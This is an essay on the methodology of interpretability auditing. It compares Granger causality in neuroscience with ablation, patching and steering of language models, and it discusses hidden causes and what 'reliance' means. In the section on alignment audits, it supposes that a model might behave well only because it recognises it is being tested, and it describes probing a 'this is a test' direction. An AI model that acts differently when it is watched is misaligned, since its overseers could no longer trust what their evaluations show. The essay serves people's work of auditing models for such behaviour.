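# What Granger causality's record in neuroscience implies for ablation-based audits of AI models

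## What Granger causality and ablation measure

Granger causality is a statistical method for testing whether one signal helps predict another. Signal X Granger-causes signal Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past and the other recorded signals give. Norbert Wiener proposed the idea in 1956, and the economist Clive Granger turned it into a usable test in 1969. Neuroscientists adopted it because it offered a way to study which parts of the brain influence which others from recordings alone, without stimulating or damaging tissue.

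Researchers who study AI models can interfere with them far more freely. In an ablation, they remove an input or internal component of a model, or replace its value, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. If the model then behaves differently, they conclude that its behaviour depended on that part. This is close to Granger's reasoning, because both methods involve leaving something out, measuring how much the result changes, and taking the change as evidence of influence. Neuroscientists have had more than twenty years to find out where that inference fails on brain data, and several of the failures have counterparts in AI models.

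### Prediction with and without a signal

The usual form of Granger's test relies on autoregressive models. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a signal as a weighted sum of recent values. Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, explain the test to neuroscientists with a pair of them. The first predicts Y from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + e(t)

The second also has X's past to work with:

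Y(t) = b₁Y(t−1) + b₂Y(t−2) + … + c₁X(t−1) + c₂X(t−2) + … + u(t)

The letters a, b and c stand for weights that the analyst estimates from the data, while e and u are the errors, meaning whatever each model fails to predict. The weights on Y's own past can differ between the two equations, because each model makes the best of the signals it has. The Granger causality from X to Y is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

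F(X→Y) = ln [ variance of e / variance of u ]

If X's past doesn't help predict Y, the error variance is the same with and without it, and F is zero. When F is 0.2, the error variance is about 1.2 times as large without X's past as with it, so including X's past reduces it by about 18%. The ratio is 2.7 when F is 1.0 and 7.4 when F is 2.0.

In *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026) simulated connected brain regions so that they knew the true strength of every connection. When they increased the strength of the connection from a region with a fast rhythm to one with a slow rhythm sixfold, its Granger value rose from 0.2 to 2.0 in one popular software package and from about 0.15 to 1 in another. When they instead strengthened the connection in the opposite direction, its Granger value barely changed. Granger values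 measure improvement in prediction, which need not match changes in a connection's strength.

Real recordings need more preparation. In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared seven people awake and under the anaesthetic propofol. They used scalp recordings to estimate the signals from a front and a back region of the cingulate cortex, and their models predicted each signal from the previous 80 milliseconds. The method assumes that a signal's mean and variance stay constant, which is seldom true of brain signals for long, so they cut the recordings into two-second pieces. Estimates from a finite sample are also biased upward, so they come out above zero even when there is no influence. To correct for this, they paired pieces from different moments, for which the true value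 had to be zero, and subtracted the average estimate for those pairs. Granger causality rose in both directions during unconsciousness in most of the subjects.

The clause about "the other recorded signals" matters a good deal in practice. Ding and colleagues describe recordings from two macaques holding down a lever while waiting for a picture to appear. In one animal, a touch area of the cortex (S1) seemed to influence an area further back, 7a. When the analysts added the past of a neighbouring area, 7b, to both models, this influence shrank and was no longer significant. That agrees with the anatomy, because S1 projects to 7b and 7b projects to 7a, but there is no known direct path from S1 to 7a. The influence of S1 on the motor cortex remained after the same check.

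### Functional and effective connectivity

*Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks* (Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues, 2008) introduced Granger causality as a technique from economics that was just emerging in neuroscience. *Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* (Lam, Lam and colleagues, 2023) lists neuroscience as one of the main fields publishing on it, along with business economics and environmental science.

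The name "Granger causality" has caused trouble. According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, Granger wrote only of "causality", and others added his name to distinguish his idea from causality based on control. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017), in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, point out that if a third process drives both X and Y, X may Granger-cause Y even though manipulating X would not affect Y. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* mentions "Granger precedence" as a possibly more accurate name.

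Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity from effective connectivity. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between recorded signals, with or without a direction. Effective connectivity is the influence that one neural element exerts on another, and analysts can infer it only through a model of the mechanism. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) describes Granger causality as the prime example of directed functional connectivity. Usage varies, though, and Cekic and colleagues count directional relationships in general as effective connectivity.

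The most popular method for estimating effective connectivity is dynamic causal modelling. The analyst writes equations for how activity in each region changes in response to the other regions, and for how that unseen activity produces the recorded signal. The analyst then fits several candidate circuits to the data and compares the evidence for them. A candidate can include regions that nobody recorded. Friston and colleagues cite Boly's study of anaesthesia, in which models with a hidden source in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, did better than models built from the cortical signals alone. The method can only choose among the circuits the analyst proposes, so its answer may be wrong if the list leaves out a better one.

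Granger causality cannot replace a model of the mechanism. In *Granger causality revisited*, Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014) show how to calculate the Granger causality that a given mechanism should produce. They note that the mechanism cannot be inferred from the Granger causality alone, because many different mechanisms produce the same statistics. Defenders of the method agree but do not consider this a defect. In *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, Barrett and Barnett (2013) answer critics who complained that Granger values did not follow the coefficients in the underlying equations. They argue that changing the units alters the coefficients but not the Granger value, so no single number could measure both effect and mechanism.

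### Parts that an auditor can remove

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. A component is a part of the model that does this computing, such as a layer or an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another.

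Single activations seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers often look for directions, which are vectors in the model's activation space that are taken to represent concepts. The further the activations point along a direction, the more strongly its concept is supposed to be present. One way to find many directions at once is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and name each one by looking at the texts on which it is active, but the name is a guess until someone tests it.

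*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an ablation test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Ten features in one layer were each active mainly when a particular name was the right answer. The readout, the quantity used to measure an ablation's effect, was the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Removing a single feature cut the gap by 0.67 on average on sentences that called for its name and did almost nothing on the others, which supports labeling each feature with its name. But removing all ten at once reduced the average gap over all sentences only from 3.71 to 3.32, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways. The average drop may also be small partly because a feature for one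 name contributes little to sentences about another.

Steering is a related technique in which the researcher adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it from them, while the model runs. Subtracting is called inhibition, and it can go further than ablation. Ablating a direction typically sets the activations' component along it to zero or to an average, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push that component well past zero, towards whatever the opposite of the concept the direction represents may be.

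An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. Good behaviour in a test cannot rule these out, because the model may behave well for a bad reason, such as recognising the test. An ablation-based audit tries to address this problem by using what changes under ablation to infer what a safety-relevant behaviour depends on. If a model still refuses a harmful request after the auditor has inhibited a direction for "this is a test", that is some evidence that the refusal did not depend on the model recognising a test.

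### Refitting and intervening

Granger causality and ablation both compare a result with and without some part. A Granger analysis fits a statistical model to passive recordings, then refits it without one signal, so the smaller model has the best weights for the signals that remain. Ablation intervenes on the system itself, disabling one part and leaving the remaining weights unchanged.

In a made-up example, a network has two inputs, A and B, which are always identical and have variance 1. The target is A plus noise of variance 0.1. Any pair of weights that adds up to one then predicts the target equally well, with an error variance of 0.1. The table shows the effect of removing A from three such networks, first by setting it to zero and then by refitting the weights without it.

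| Weights on A and B | Error variance with A set to zero | Log ratio, ablation | Log ratio, refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0 |

Refitting gives zero every time, because B supplies all the information that A does. Barrett and Barnett defend such zeros as correct, because a signal that the others fully determine has no independent influence. Zero is correct as a description of the data, but an auditor who took it as a description of the first network would clear an input on which that network depends completely.

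Ablation does detect the dependence, and it also distinguishes three networks whose outputs agree on every input they will ever receive. But in the last row, the third network without A has an error variance of 3.7, whereas always guessing the average would give 1.1. Removing A creates a situation that never otherwise arises, in which A is zero and B is not. Only part of the 3.7 therefore reflects how the network normally works, and the rest reflects how it behaves when broken.

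Granger causality and ablation differ in whether the remaining signals can stand in for the missing one, and allowing this doesn't require training a second model. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, explain that fitting the two regressions separately makes the estimates worse, and that better software fits only the full model and derives the reduced one from it mathematically. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) takes a comparable approach with a model that predicts one neuron's activity from that of others. It removes an input by averaging the model's predictions over the values that input takes given the other inputs, without changing the parameters. In the three networks above, this averaging would fill in A from B and find no loss.

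Intervention has advantages over passive recording. In any analysis of passive recordings, including those from inside an AI model, a hidden common cause (an unrecorded factor that drives two variables) can make one variable look like a cause of the other. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* describes a Granger test for the attention heads of a language model, with layer depth in place of time. The test needs no intervention, but according to the page, inputs that two heads share can produce a false link between them. An ablation would expose the false link, because changing the first head's output would leave the second unchanged if only a shared input connected them. Unlike with a brain, the experimenter also knows the order of the computation from the model's design, can record all of it, and can run the same input twice with a single change.

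But ablation has problems that Granger analysis does not. The altered model may enter a state unlike any that occurred in training, as the third network did. The result can depend on what value the experimenter substitutes for the missing one. And although the weights stay fixed, later layers still respond to the change, sometimes in ways that mask its effect.

### Granger's criterion in machine learning

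Some machine-learning researchers have adopted Granger's definition, and within about a year their work moved from refitting to intervening. *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018) describes a network designed to report how important each of its inputs is. Each input has its own small network, an "expert", and other networks, the gates, set how much each expert contributes to the final answer. Ordinary training does not ensure that the gates reflect importance, so the researchers trained auxiliary predictors alongside the main network, one with access to all the experts and the others each missing one. An expert's Granger-causal contribution is the rise in error when it is missing, and a penalty during training pulls the gates towards these contributions. Each auxiliary predictor learns its own weights, as the reduced model does in a Granger analysis.

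*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) applies Granger's criterion without refitting the model. It masks one input of a finished model with zeros or with the input's average, and records how much the error grows. A second model then learns to predict these scores, which makes explaining a new case quick. Schwab and Karlen argue that Granger's definition is better justified here than with observational data. The definition assumes that the cause comes first and that the analyst has all the relevant variables. A model's inputs always precede its output, and on deterministic hardware nothing else affects the output.

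The argument is sound, and it explains why an intervention on a model can support a causal claim that brain recordings cannot. But it does not address the problem of the third network. The 2018 paper had itself listed a main drawback of methods that perturb inputs, such as masking, which is that the perturbed examples may not belong to the original data distribution. The 2019 experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they scored each explanation by masking the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the model's answer changed.

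Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, brought the idea back to time series. They train one network to predict all the signals together, then blank out the past of one signal and compare the prediction errors with and without it, without refitting. In some versions they also blank out signals at random during training, so that the network learns to handle missing inputs. This is a sensible compromise between the two approaches, though in one set of simulations a well-regularised network recovered the true structure without this step. In simulations with three signals, the method separated real influences from absent ones perfectly for two of the three arrangements. For the third, a chain in which A drives B and B drives C, it scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

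Others treat ablation as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) compared the importance that a network's learned gates assigned to seven features of brain recordings with the harm done by removing each feature. The two rankings were negatively correlated, and the feature whose removal did the most harm had the lowest gate importance. The gate rankings were also consistent across training runs, so repeating the training would not have exposed the error.

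## Saying what "relies on" means before testing it

Auditors who use ablation to test a claim such as "the model's refusals rely on recognising a test" first need to settle what that claim means. This step is easy to skip because every ablation produces a number, and auditors may be tempted to call that number reliance. Users of Granger causality were similarly tempted to call Granger values "influence", and in 2017 a public dispute began over what those values mean.

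### The dispute over Granger values

Much brain activity is rhythmic, so neuroscientists often ask how strongly one region influences another at a particular frequency. In the 1980s the econometrician John Geweke extended Granger's measure to answer such questions by dividing total influence among frequencies. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, argued that the usual estimates of this extended measure are unreliable and that even its true values are hard to interpret in neuroscience.

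To examine the estimates, they simulated three signals with rhythms of 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. The 40-cycle signal drove the 10-cycle one, which drove the 50-cycle one, and no signal depended on more than three past values. When the full and reduced models were fitted separately, as was common practice, using three past values of each signal gave strongly biased estimates. Using 20 gave estimates that varied widely from one simulated recording to the next. Stokes's 2015 thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, also reports false peaks and negative values at some frequencies, although the true value is never below zero.

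The problem comes from the reduced model, which leaves out X. If X drives Y and also depends on its own past, every past value of Y carries some information about X. Without X, the best prediction of Y therefore uses all of Y's past. A model with three past values misses some of this information, while a model with 20 has many more weights to estimate from the same data.

The problem of interpretation appeared in a simulation with two signals. The sender had a 50-cycle rhythm, and the receiver's own rhythm was 10, 30 or 50 cycles. The Granger values were identical in all three cases, even though the receiver's activity was not. A made-up example shows why:

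Y(t) = aY(t−1) + cX(t−1) + noise

Suppose that X is unpredictable from its own past, that X and the noise both have variance 1, and that c is 1. The full and reduced models both include Y's past, so the term aY(t−1) adds nothing to either model's error. The error variance is 2 without X and 1 with it, which makes the Granger value ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever a is. But a pulse in X disturbs Y for only one step when a is 0, and takes more than twenty steps to fade when a is 0.9. X's contribution to Y's variance also rises, from 1 when a is 0 to 5.3 when a is 0.9. The Granger value also depends on both X's variance and the strength of the connection, c, so it is still 0.69 if c doubles and X's variance falls to a quarter.

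Two replies argued that methods that fit only the full model had already solved the estimation problem. In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (2017), Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues repeated the three-signal simulation 100 times and obtained estimates close to the true values where there was a connection and close to zero where there was none. In *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018), Barnett, Barrett and Seth ran it 10,000 times and got no negative values. Some bias and variance remained, but less than separate fits had produced with any number of past values. *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018) reached the same conclusion with two methods, one of which does not use an autoregressive model.

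On interpretation, Barnett and colleagues replied that Stokes and Purdon were asking for a mechanism, which is the purpose of dynamic causal modelling, whereas Granger causality measures "directed information flow". This phrase refers to transfer entropy, the amount by which X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's next value when Y's own past is already known. Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy for signals with a joint normal distribution. The receiver's own dynamics are part of what is already known, so they don't affect the measure. Faes and colleagues considered this entirely reasonable. As a practical remedy, they proposed multiplying the receiver's power at each frequency by the share of it that comes from the sender, and the result did differ among the three receivers.

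Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, conceded the point about estimation. They regretted missing some of the earlier work and noted that many analysts were still fitting two models, probably without knowing the risk. But they maintained their position on interpretation, arguing that neuroscientists usually want to know what produces an effect, so in practice they will tend to read "information flow" as mechanism even if the two are distinct in theory.

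Stokes and Purdon showed that a common practice gives bad estimates, which was useful while people still followed it. The problem was not a flaw in Granger causality itself, and other researchers had described it by 2006 and published remedies before 2015. Nobody disputed the mathematics showing that Granger causality is independent of the receiver's dynamics. Barnett and colleagues established that this independence follows from the definition and is not an error.

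But that defends the measure, not the conclusions people draw from it, and later writing supports the worry about users. In their 2023 review, Lam and colleagues describe a Granger study of rehabilitation as a study of effective connectivity. They also write that a Granger test revealed a connection between brain regions "which affected the internet gaming disorder severity". Other users are more careful. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* restricts the word "causality" to information flow and acknowledges that this is somewhat abstract. The difference matters in practice too, because Granger analysis can fail to recover the connections of a known circuit. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) describe work on a crab where this happened in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*.

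Even "information flow" can mean more than one quantity. *Dissecting Spectral Granger Causality through Partial Information Decomposition* (Faes, Mijatovic and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence that several signals carry redundantly from the influence they carry only in combination.

### Similar wording in research on AI models

Researchers who study the insides of AI models also use causal words loosely. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with what the procedure behind each claim could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use out of habit without a causal meaning, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of error.

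Their example is refusal. If a model's activations in some layer predict whether it will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist with a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

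In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions under which a measured effect would support their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without saying why. These counts are weak evidence about the field, because the ten papers were hand-picked and the coders in a further check of 30 saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu's main point, which does not depend on the counts, is that measuring how much changed after an intervention does not explain why that change identifies one mechanism and rules out others.

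### Five meanings of reliance

"The model relies on S", where S is an input, a component or a direction, can mean at least five things. In the table, x and x′ are inputs from a stated set, and S(x) is the value that S takes on input x. The readout r(x) is 1 if the unmodified model shows the behaviour, such as refusing, and 0 if it does not. After the auditor sets S to a replacement value v, the readout is r(x; S=v).

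| Claim | Formal statement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| S is necessary on these inputs | r(x) = 1 and r(x; S=v) = 0 | Ablate S on inputs that normally produce the behaviour |
| S is sufficient | r(x) = 1, r(x′) = 0 and r(x′; S=S(x)) = 1 | Copy S from a run with the behaviour into a run without it |
| S carries information that the model uses | r(x; S=S(x′)) ≠ r(x), where x and x′ differ only in that information | Swap the values of S between matched inputs |
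| S acts directly, and not only through another part M | r(x; S=v, M=M(x)) ≠ r(x) | Ablate S while keeping M at its original value |
| S matters for this behaviour and not for general competence | r changes, while q, a readout of some unrelated ability, does not | Repeat the same ablation on other tasks |

The formal statement of necessity concerns individual inputs, but most experiments report an average. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and 80 after S is ablated. It may have stopped refusing ten requests, with no other changes. Or it may have stopped refusing 20 and started refusing the ten it used to answer, in which case S affects 30 requests and works against refusal on ten of them.

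Joshi and colleagues place necessity for a particular input on the highest rung of their ladder of evidence, because establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed when S changes. This requirement is a serious obstacle in studying brains but a smaller one in auditing AI models, because the auditor can run the same input again and change only S. If the model's word choice is partly random, the auditor can compare probabilities or reuse the same random draws. It remains open whether giving S the replacement value amounts to removing it.

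The claim also holds only for the inputs used to test it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such experiments support no conclusion about behaviour on other kinds of prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes this kind of limit in its definition by treating a reported effect as an average over a stated population of interventions. An auditor who tries many components and reports on all of them averages over a different population from an auditor who chose a single component in advance.

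Researchers use **sufficiency** to mean two different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. It recommends testing for this with activation patching, in which the auditor runs the model on a prompt that lacks the relevant information, copies in the component's activations from a run on a prompt that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. But the whole model is active during that test, so a component can pass without meeting the definition.

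*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, comes closer to the definition. It sets every component to zero except a proposed circuit, a group of components thought to produce the behaviour together, and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour alone. This test is much harder to pass, and a circuit might fail it only because it depends on ordinary background activity from the rest of the model.

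Sufficiency in the weaker sense is easy to mistake for a full explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in an early layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words is enough to make the model predict "Prize". That activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, so the experiment doesn't show the attention head's role, although the unmodified model needs the head to predict "Prize".

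Steering is also evidence of sufficiency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says it "suggests sufficiency in a context", while ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution". If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the auditor has found a way to cause refusals, but the model may never produce refusals that way by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a case in which a patch reproduced the right output through components that were disconnected or dormant in normal use. The paper points out that a claim about mechanism concerns the computation of the unmodified model. A claim that a model relies on something also concerns the unmodified model.

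A part may be necessary without carrying any information about the input. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and later layers work properly only when they receive a 5. Setting the component to zero would ruin the model's behaviour, but swapping its value between two inputs would change nothing. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, distinguishes these two experiments. It uses "necessity" for patches from a contrasting example, and describes the result of setting a component to zero only as the effect of removing it.

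This distinction matters for an audit of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The auditor wants to know whether the difference between a test and ordinary use affects what the model does. Zeroing a direction can change behaviour even if the activation along it is the same in both settings, so a better experiment runs the test with that activation set to its value in ordinary use.

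The choice of matched inputs determines which information the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version picks out those that deal with the language. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike, however much they contribute. If a test prompt and an ordinary one also differ in length, tone or subject, the experiment will mix several kinds of information.

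Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the concept can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the concept, because later layers may never use that information.

**Direct and indirect effects.** Suppose S feeds into M and both affect the readout, which here is a score rather than a yes or no. If the readout is S + 2M and M copies S, changing S from 1 to 0 lowers the readout by 3. If the auditor keeps M at 1, the same change lowers it by only 1, which is the direct effect. In nonlinear models, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If the readout is S times M, changing only S from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1, and so does changing only M or changing both.

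The macaque analysis addressed the same question by adding area 7b to both models. In an AI model, the usual tool is path patching, which lets the changed value reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot show whether A affects C only through B, or affects C directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect. An auditor may need to know which is true. For example, a direction for "this is a test" could act on refusal directly, or by changing the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. In the second case, anything else that changed that estimate would also affect refusals.

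**Specificity.** Ablating an entire layer may well stop a model from refusing only because the model can no longer write sensible sentences. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact, and an ablation may do damage by removing any of this information. The auditor therefore needs to measure some unrelated abilities too. Stricter tests compare the effect of ablating the chosen part with the effect of ablating other parts of similar size.

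A single experiment can show that a model relies on features in one sense but mostly not in another. In the GPT-2 study of names, removing a feature mattered mainly for sentences that called for its name, which is evidence of specificity. But the model almost always chose correctly without any of the ten features, so they were not necessary for most sentences.

### What a model uses and what its data contain

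All five claims are about a particular trained model. Granger causality answers a question about data, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Two differences in average error make the contrast explicit:

Reliance of the model on S = error of this model with S ablated − error of this model intact

Usefulness of S in the data = lowest error achievable without S − lowest error achievable with S

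A feature can be useful in the data even if the model ignores it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). They explained its predictions with Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added.

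The method has two common versions. The interventional version breaks the links between the features whose values it fixes and the rest, and it gave BMI no credit. The observational version uses known features to infer unknown ones, and it gave BMI credit because BMI correlates with the features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. Using data on loans, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The model's predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to someone who wants to change the bank's decision. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the trained model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored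 others that mattered just as much. That ranking would be more useful to a biologist, who wants to find the genes that affect the response whether or not the model used them.

Most audits resemble the loan example, but a model can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from other inputs even if its developers left it out. Chen and colleagues suggest the observational version as one way to detect this. An auditor must therefore say whether S is an input or the information that the input carries. The model above, for example, does not use BMI as an input, but its predictions still vary with BMI.

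Retraining a model without S answers only the question about the data. The remove-and-retrain procedure in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deletes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on what is left. The paper acknowledges that the explanation was about the original model, not the new one. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that the new model may learn from features the original left unused, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. A developer deciding whether to filter something out of the training data might want such an experiment, but it is the wrong one for an auditor who needs to know why the present model refuses a request.

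Keeping the model fixed does not completely remove the ambiguity. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes replacement values chosen without regard to the other inputs from values chosen to be consistent with them. With the second kind, a model that depends entirely on S can appear not to depend on S at all, as with the made-up networks whose two inputs were identical.

*Causal-INSIGHT* (Redden, Wang and Li, 2026) defines what a model depends on separately from the influences in the data, but its tests separate the two less clearly. The method takes a trained model that predicts several signals over time, sets one signal to an extreme value at one moment, and records how the predictions for the others change. The paper describes the result as a map of what the model depends on, which matches the influences in the data only under further assumptions, such as no hidden common cause.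 However, it scores the maps against the true connections in simulated data. A low score could therefore mean that the map misrepresented the model, or that it correctly described a model that had learned the wrong connections.

### Writing the claim down

For an audit to be valid, the auditor must state the claim before the ablation begins. The claim should specify the part, the inputs, the replacement value, the readout, the kind of reliance at issue, and a result that would count against it. "Refusal relies on evaluation awareness" does not meet this condition. An auditor could instead predict that, on 300 listed harmful requests, replacing the value of the "this is a test" direction with its value from matched ordinary requests will lower the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points and leave scores on a general-knowledge test unchanged. Lin and Liu would also have the auditor list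 the assumptions that connect this result to the claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. Whatever the outcome, the auditor must not claim a broader or different kind of reliance than the one the audit set out to test.

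## Telling the removed part from things that vary with it

Suppose an auditor writes down a claim about a "this is a test" direction, inhibits it, and finds that the model refuses less often. The result supports the claim only if the direction represents recognising a test. If it partly represents something else that usually comes with tests, the fall in refusals may be unrelated to evaluation awareness. Users of Granger causality have a similar problem with causes they did not record.

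### How a hidden common cause creates a link

In a made-up example, an unrecorded signal Z reaches X after one step and Y after two:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

Z is white noise with variance 1, so its past values don't help predict its next value. X and Y each have their own independent noise with variance 0.25.

Y's own past doesn't help predict Y either, because each value of Y depends on a fresh value of Z. Without X, the error variance is therefore the whole variance of Y, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. But X(t−1) contains Z(t−2), the same value of Z that is about to reach Y. The best estimate of Z(t−2) from X is 0.8 times X(t−1), which leaves an error variance of 0.2. Y's own noise adds 0.25, for a total of 0.45. The Granger value is then:

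F(X→Y) = ln(1.25 / 0.45) ≈ 1.02

Yet X has no influence on Y. If an experimenter sets X by hand, Y still receives Z as before. Because the Granger value from Y to X is zero, the influence appears to run one way, from X to Y.

Recording Z solves the problem, because X adds nothing once both models include Z's past. A noisy recording solves it only partly. If the noise has variance 0.25, the Granger value falls to 0.22 rather than to zero.

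*VARX Granger Analysis* (Parra, Nentwich and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from human physiology. In 26 minutes of recordings from people doing a rhythmic breathing task, pupil size and heart rate each seemed to influence the other. Both links vanished when the researchers added breathing to the analysis. Breathing affected pupil size and was linked with heart rate in both directions.

The missing cause can also be an external input, such as the film a patient is watching during a brain recording. Parra and colleagues say that researchers typically ignore such inputs for lack of tools, and they provide software that includes them. But adding every available signal as an input can create false links. One appeared in their simulations when they treated a third variable as an input although the two signals influenced it. Others had proposed running the analysis on time-reversed data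 to check for hidden causes, but when Parra and colleagues tried this, they got false links in every condition they tested. Because researchers observe only a tiny fraction of the brain's variables, Parra and colleagues consider the risk of hidden causes too great to treat the results as a map of causes.

### The crab's pyloric circuit

Neuroscientists can rarely check a Granger analysis against the true wiring, but they can for the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that produces a rhythm in the crab's stomach. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit's connections in lobsters by recording from inside the neurons and deleting cells, which is a kind of ablation. The core of the circuit is the same in crabs. Three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire in that order over and over. The PD neurons belong to a pacemaker that keeps the rhythm going. PD and LP inhibit each other, as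 do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but no connection runs from PY to PD.

Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings of this circuit from four animals. In all four, they found links from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. These links form a ring that follows the order of firing, but the ring includes one connection that doesn't exist in the circuit and omits three that do.

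The researchers attribute the false link to the regular rhythm. PD fires at a predictable delay after PY because of its own pacemaker, so PY's activity helps predict PD's next burst without causing it. The pacemaker's state acts much like Z in the made-up example, since it affects both when PY fires and when PD fires next. The statistical model included only the last 400 milliseconds of PD's past, or about 40% of a cycle. But given a full cycle, the model could predict each neuron so well from its own past that no other neuron would improve the prediction, and the real links would disappear too.

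A simulation supports this explanation. When Kispersky and colleagues simulated neurons connected like the pyloric circuit but firing irregularly, the false link was not significant (p = 0.33) and four of the five real connections were. The fifth, from PD to PY, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), though Srinivasan and Stevens describe it as correctly predicted in their commentary on the work.

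Kispersky and colleagues also analysed 84 simulated circuits with a pacemaker, in which they knew the strength of every connection. The Granger values had almost no linear relationship with those strengths for any of the five connections, with r-squared between 0.00 and 0.05 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The strength from PY to PD was zero in every circuit, but its Granger value averaged 0.22 in circuits with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in less regular ones. The 84 circuits were 12 circuits simulated at seven temperatures each, so they are not 84 independent pieces of evidence, but the results show no sign of a relationship that more circuits might have confirmed. The researchers' explanation is that a Granger value combines the strength of a connection with the properties of the neuron that receives it.

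They also tried partial Granger causality, which is meant to remove the effects of shared external inputs and unrecorded neurons, but the values did not change. Such a correction can remove only the kinds of hidden influence it assumes, and here the problem came from a rhythm inside one of the recorded neurons.

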